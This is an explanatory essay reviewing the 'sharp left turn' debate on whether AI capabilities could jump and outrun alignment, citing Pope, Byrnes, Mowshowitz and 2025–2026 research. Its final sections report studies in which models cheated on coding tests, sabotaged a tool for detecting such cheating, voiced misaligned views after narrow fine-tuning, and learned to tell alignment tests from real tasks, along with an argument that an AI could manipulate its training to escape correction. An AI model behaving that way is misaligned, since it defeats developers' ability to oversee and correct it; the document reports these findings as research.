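Mowshowitz thought Pope's conclusion would fail even if Pope had human history right. He imagined that civilisation had instead developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argued that this would surely reassure anyone worried about a sharp left turn. If that history would have lowered our estimate of the danger, the actual history ought to raise it.

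On Soares's view, general features of optimization made the human jump almost certain, and without them it would almost certainly not have happened. Pope answered that the jump was almost certain either way, because of the peculiar way evolution works. If so, the jump is not evidence for or against the existence of those features.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let G be the claim that general causes produce sharp left turns, and H the fact that humans had one. Then

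P(G | H) = P(G) × P(H | G) / [P(G) × P(H | G) + P(not G) × P(H | not G)]

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone who had not yet considered the human case gave G a probability of 20%, and that general causes would have made a human takeoff certain. If the takeoff had a probability of 0.5 without them, the answer is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%. Other assumptions give other answers:

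| Probability of a human takeoff without general causes | Probability of general causes after seeing the takeoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 22% |
| 1 | 20% |

In every row but the last, Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence, although in the fourth row it is too weak to matter much. In the last row, there is no update.

Pope also called Mowshowitz's imagined history close to impossible, and said that it would contradict nearly all his models of how optimization leads to greater ability. This objection follows from his position, though it may look like an evasion. If a takeoff was certain in any case, a history without one could not have happened, and imagining it does not help us decide how to treat the real one.

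It is difficult to be certain that human evolution provides no evidence at all. That would be true only if the takeoff was exactly as likely with general causes as without them. Pope accepts that an overhang was not sufficient by itself, so humans might have had one and still not taken off. This alone does not make the two probabilities differ, because the extra conditions could have been equally necessary in both cases. But someone who is unsure of the mechanism has little reason to make the probabilities exactly equal, and Kulveit's objections are reasons to be unsure.

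Pope's second argument is that even causes common to evolution and AI have different effects in each. More optimization power brings faster progress in both. For AI, this predicts only that present trends will continue, but for humans it predicts an explosion of progress, because culture released something like a billion times more optimization power in a short time. (That figure counts all of a brain's updates, unlike his estimate of 100,000 in the essay.) He concludes that evolution holds only trivial lessons for AI, such as that human-level intelligence is possible and that retraining a system on different data will change its behaviour.

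This is less sweeping than the essay's statement that there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz also conceded that he had read the statement too broadly. He agreed that if the human jump was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms that made it so instead of citing the jump. He thought people cite it because the mechanisms are not obvious to most of them until they have seen the result.

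Another defender of Soares objected that Pope had answered a different argument. Pope describes his target as the claim that training will create an "inner thing" that gains abilities faster than gradient descent can add them. Soares's argument about how good reasoning is useful everywhere does not obviously depend on one. Gradient descent could produce the general reasoner directly, and the reasoner's goals could still be wrong.

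### Whether human desires show training missing its target

Pope explains people's indifference to genetic fitness by treating each person as a separate training run. Mowshowitz accepts this for the sake of argument but does not find it reassuring. If each person is a separate run, he argues, what people come to want depends entirely on how the brain learns and on the data and conditions it encounters. AI developers will keep changing all of these as they build more capable systems, so those systems' goals could keep changing too.

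Pope found the objection baffling, since he could not see where else a system's goals might come from. Programmers' intentions affect an AI only through their choice of its data, training conditions and learning method. Mowshowitz replied that they now agreed that changes in training can dramatically alter a system's goals, and that this was what worried him. They disagree about whether developers can choose training well enough for systems far more capable than today's. Human evolution provides little evidence on that question, because natural selection did not choose what people learned.

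Jacob Cannell, commenting on Kulveit's post, rejected the example for another reason. Humans number about 8 billion and chimpanzees at most about 300,000, so he considered our species a spectacular success in evolutionary terms, even though some people use contraception. Others answered that natural selection acts on genes, not species, and would still favor people who cared far more about reproducing. Cannell's point weakens the idea that human desires fail completely to serve reproduction. But a species can multiply without its members caring about fitness, and Soares is worried about the AI's motives.

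A related discussion on LessWrong separated two claims that people often conflate. The weaker is that a drive need not keep serving its original purpose when circumstances change. The stronger is that human history shows behaviour departing from that purpose almost beyond recognition. One participant accepted only the weaker claim, because most people still want much of what their ancestors wanted, including children. A defender of the analogy replied that the weaker claim is enough. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are old, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only after people had learned how to eradicate a disease.

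The smallpox example shows that old drives can produce radically new actions. It does not answer Pope's objection, because it also compares people who grew up in different worlds. Mowshowitz came closer to answering it when he said that individuals also change their behaviour abruptly once they gain new powers and realise they can use them. That would be a change within a single training run, but he did not develop it into a detailed case.

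### From natural selection to selective breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the comparison with natural selection in their 2025 book. In the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", they use it to argue that gradient descent will not reliably give an AI the goals its developers want. Neither seems to have published a direct reply to Pope's essay.

In 2026 a LessWrong contributor proposed selective breeding as a closer comparison. Unlike natural selection, breeders decide which behaviour to reward and in what surroundings, as AI developers do. People bred dogs to behave well in human company, so it would be strange to judge them by whether they maximise their genetic fitness in every possible environment. Judged by their behaviour around people, dogs turned out quite well. Over about ten thousand years they developed lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal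 response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

The contributor did not think this proved AI safe, since a superintelligent dog might decide to replace humanity with owners who played with it more. But the contributor argued that gradient descent has advantages over breeding. It adjusts every part of a network directly instead of relying on chance mutations, and it can teach a network complex ideas, such as what its developers intend, that no breeder could put into a dog's genes. The contributor granted that an AI may understand such an idea without being motivated by it.

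The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already made a similar comparison. He thought breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably work across the present range of human ability, and might fail only far beyond it. A critic of the book complained that he could find no answer to this argument in the chapter's supplementary material. A member of MIRI's staff offered one, speaking for himself and adding that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen his answer.

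His example was the tiger, which is bright orange because its prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but did nothing about how they look to animals with better colour vision. He argued that training will likewise shape an AI only in the respects that developers think to test, and may leave it very strange in others. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal, could not produce pugs without breathing problems.

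The critic replied that the outcome of training is less arbitrary than this suggests. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their data, and developers can supply billions of examples, far more guidance than any breeder can give. The staff member agreed that this tendency exists but thought it too weak to rely on. Neither thought this made AI safe, and both saw a danger in developers not knowing which training data would produce the behaviour they want.

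## The dispute over whether AI could make a similar jump

AI could still make a sudden jump for reasons unrelated to human evolution. Pope described two ways this could happen, through AIs doing AI research or gathering their own data. In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a third, in which somebody gets autonomous learning to work reliably in a language model or another equally general system.

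### Learning without new data

Byrnes gave the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero improved in a similar way by playing against itself. The language models of 2023 could not do this. More training on the same text soon stopped helping, and the reasoning a model produced while answering a question did not change its parameters.

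Pope expected any AI takeoff to be less abrupt, easier to manage and less general than the human one. Byrnes doubted all three. He noted that AlphaZero, one of the first systems of its kind that worked at all, became superhuman within days, and he argued that a reliable method of autonomous learning would presumably help in every field.

Byrnes developed the argument in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, his January 2025 review of the debate. He wrote that progress needs a source of new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which later ideas build on earlier successes. Natural selection has all three, and so does science. He thinks Pope explains only the first, by pointing out that humans transmit ideas far faster than other animals do and that language models are similar to humans in this respect. An AI with only that ability, he argues, could keep up with human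 knowledge and add a little to it while people judged the results. It would need all three to go far beyond human knowledge, as modern knowledge has gone far beyond ancient Egypt's.

Byrnes argued that this would not require more computing power. Over the past 100,000 years, people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains, and without anyone giving them better data. Language models, by contrast, have improved because developers keep supplying larger networks, new data and new training methods. Byrnes therefore separates autonomous learning from AIs doing AI research, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer descendants. He uses "sharp left turn" for the transition to open-ended autonomous learning. He would bet that this transition will take longer than a single training run, but he expects people to waste the extra time.

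Pope's main defence, that AI developers have no resource overhang, does not address this. He told Byrnes that he did not expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its predecessors. Byrnes replied that better algorithms and autonomous learning were much more plausible causes of a jump. Pope agreed that they were more likely causes, and said his essay was mainly about whether evolution is evidence. His agreement does not contradict the essay's title, but a reader who accepts the essay can still expect a sharp left turn for other reasons.

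Another commenter argued that AI learns inefficiently in many ways, and that a large enough improvement in any of them would cause a fast takeoff. He saw no reason to expect bigger leaps in autonomous learning than in the others. Byrnes asked him to imagine spending a week trying to think of a good AI experiment, either by reading random papers at exactly one second per word or by following his own leads. The commenter agreed that a person would do far better with the second method, but he thought the AI systems of the time learned more efficiently by predicting human text.

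A third participant suggested that human culture might give AI an overhang after all. Once an AI understands what it reads well enough to direct its own learning, everything on the internet could suddenly become much more useful to it. Someone answered that developers would use up this advantage gradually if they had each model filter the training data for the next.

### Whether judgment sets the limit

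Pope replied to Byrnes that a system can learn autonomously only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than it is at producing good ones. It can then produce many attempts, score them and train on the best. Chess and mathematics meet this condition because checking a win or a proof is easier than finding one. Pope thought language models could already learn autonomously wherever they met it, up to the limit of their ability to judge. He added that this limit "might improve as they get better at generation".

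Byrnes considers that parenthesis the central point. People built all of mathematics without software to check their proofs. They relied on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together, and this sense improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. It also works in fields with no equivalent of a proof checker, such as law, military strategy and moral philosophy.

Byrnes also used this to dispute Pope's claim that the need for new experiments would hold AI back. He argued that discovery requires evidence, but that judgment drives and guides the work. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, and the data they need may already be in badly analysed papers. So counting an AI's experiments doesn't show how far it has gone beyond human knowledge.

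Experiments still take time, and a commenter on Pope's essay calculated how much this could limit an AI. Suppose a person needs a week to design an AI experiment that has a 50% chance of success, while an AI needs an hour and has a 75% chance. If the experiment takes three weeks to run, the AI averages 0.75 successes every 21 days and the person 0.5 every 28 days, so the AI is only twice as productive despite being much faster and better at design. The calculation supports Pope in fields with slow experiments, but it does not apply to mathematics.

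AI has since advanced most dramatically in mathematics. Byrnes wrote in his review that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the program Lean had checked the proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. The question, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions.

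These results show that AI can go well beyond existing human knowledge in at least one field. They do not favor either Pope or Byrnes, because both expected reliable checking to help. They also do not show that the systems improved their own parameters by thinking, as Byrnes's mathematicians improve their own minds.

Models do worse on tasks without a reliable checker, which are a better test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also failed at the judgment that Pope's condition requires, preferring their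 own output to better human work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness when it tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

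So far, AI has advanced most where Pope said it could teach itself. But models' poor judgment in 2026 also fits the view of Byrnes, who never claimed that existing models had human-like judgment. In 2025 he wrote that they had some judgment but could not build on it, because a model that noticed a mistake in one conversation did not remove the mistaken belief from its permanent knowledge. A stronger test would be whether a model's judgment keeps improving in a field without an answer key when people stop correcting it.

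### Reasoning models and the nested loops

Reasoning models came after Pope's essay. Developers train them to produce long chains of thought, partly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Two readers of the essay disagreed about whether this training meets Pope's three conditions for repeating the human jump.

The comparison is strongest on the first condition, a training objective that doesn't include human values, such as a reward for correct mathematics or working code. But the model has already learned about human values from text before this training begins.

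If one chain of thought corresponds to one life, it falls far short of the second condition, that the inner optimizer be billions of times more powerful than the outer one. A chain of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) contains 100,000 steps, while Pope estimated 1.26 billion updates for a human generation. The steps also differ in kind, because Pope was counting changes to the brain itself, while writing a chain of thought leaves the network's parameters unchanged until gradient descent updates them.

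Pope's third condition, a lack of supervision, is not met as long as developers can read and correct the AI's reasoning. A critic of the essay argued that a sharp left turn could happen even with supervision, because an inner learner could improve too quickly for corrections to arrive in time, or could manipulate its training so that corrections have no effect. Pope answered that developers can choose how often to supervise a system and can intervene whenever they want. This reply addresses the objection about speed better than the one about manipulation.

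Reasoning training does resemble culture in that it preserves some of what a model discovers while thinking. The gains can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after their initial training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

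That is a large improvement from a new use of an existing kind of network, which should make Pope's readers less confident that developers waste nothing important. But it still did not recover wasted learning on the scale that humans did. One commenter defended Pope by pointing out that training used far more computing power than a model's learning within a conversation, so even preserving that learning perfectly would not create a process stronger than gradient descent. The commenter added "at least currently", and the argument weakens as developers use more computing power for long chains of thought.

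### Whether progress has sped up

Pope expected AI progress to accelerate sharply around the time AIs contribute more to AI research than humans do. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By that measure, DeepMind had not reached the point where Pope expected progress to accelerate.

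DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, soon sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The two statements are compatible, because AI could be a major part of the work without making progress faster than before, but neither measures how much AI contributed.

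OpenAI has published more detailed figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after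 it.

Pope's critics could point to this as a jump, but its cause is uncertain. gw (2026) offered an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power it had been unable to use before. If this is right, an AI company did have a resource overhang, contrary to what Pope's account would suggest, but the overhang made progress about seven times faster, not 100,000 times.

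The figures also cover only part of what makes a model capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz noted that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training. Mowshowitz also passed on a concern that a change in how the models divide text into tokens had distorted the comparison. He mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, which he doubted but thought possible.

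Broader measures of ability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. One model can predict text better than another but gain less from thinking for longer.

Those broader measures had sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025. It thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence for this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

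The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, suspects that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025 simply because the company began large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress had sped up by about as much in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and each company sped up once. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's acceleration is not evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

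The pace of AI progress has thus been uneven, doubling or, on one measure, rising sevenfold. These increases are closer to the less abrupt takeoff Pope described than to the human jump he calculated. They do not rule out a later, larger jump, particularly one from autonomous learning, which Byrnes does not expect to follow from trends in existing methods.

### Whether alignment has carried over

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model for AI training. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them brains that learn, along with drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She tests them in the Africa of the time, where they behave as she hoped, and then leaves them alone. When she returns in 2025, people suppress the hunger she gave them with drugs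 and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

In the story, people's inventions changed their world until their old drives produced behaviour that Ev had not foreseen. Byrnes expects an autonomously learning AI to create new options for itself in the same way. Pope's objection about separate training runs still partly applies, because each human generation learns afresh, whereas a single AI could carry its values with it. Developers can also watch their AI, whereas Ev did not watch humans. One reader added that developers give AI much more detailed guidance than a few drives, including court decisions, works of philosophy and written rules of conduct.

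Byrnes replied that nobody can settle the matter by observing today's models, because the sharp left turn has not happened yet. Soares had said much the same in 2022. Experiments on current models can still test some of Pope's more specific claims, such as his expectation that training a model to act in a certain way mainly affects how it behaves in similar situations.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

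Pope had doubted that small parts of the training data could easily ruin alignment. This experiment shows that a small, narrow dataset can do considerable damage when developers train on it separately at the end. Pope, however, was discussing examples scattered through an enormous body of text, where they might do less harm. The model also did not become more capable, so the result is little evidence about whether alignment survives a leap in ability.

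MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary AI development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but not when it carried out tasks as an agent.

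The last result counts against Pope's optimism, because a standard alignment technique worked in one setting and failed in another without any leap in ability. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated. That fits Pope's view that developers can find and fix such problems, at least while they can detect them.

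Data can also have less influence than either study suggests. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment OpenAI ran in March 2026 on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After the initial training, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training.

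| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Good examples best, bad examples worst |
| Conversations | Mostly similar for good and bad examples, both equal to or better than no documents |
| Tasks carried out as an agent | No significant difference on average |

The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents, as Pope would expect. The model did not become broadly misaligned after training on stories about misaligned AI, or reliably aligned after training on stories about aligned AI. On one conversation test, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI suggested that examples of failure might have helped the model notice alignment problems, and warned that either kind of document might simply have made it better at recognising tests.

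Models' ability to recognise tests is a growing problem for all such evidence. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 study that compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because a situation looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model knows it is being tested. Models can develop this ability without a sharp left turn, but it would make one harder to predict.

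METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It considered the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement therefore rests mostly on limits to capability that a sharp left turn would remove, though the review cannot show that alignment will fail as AI improves.
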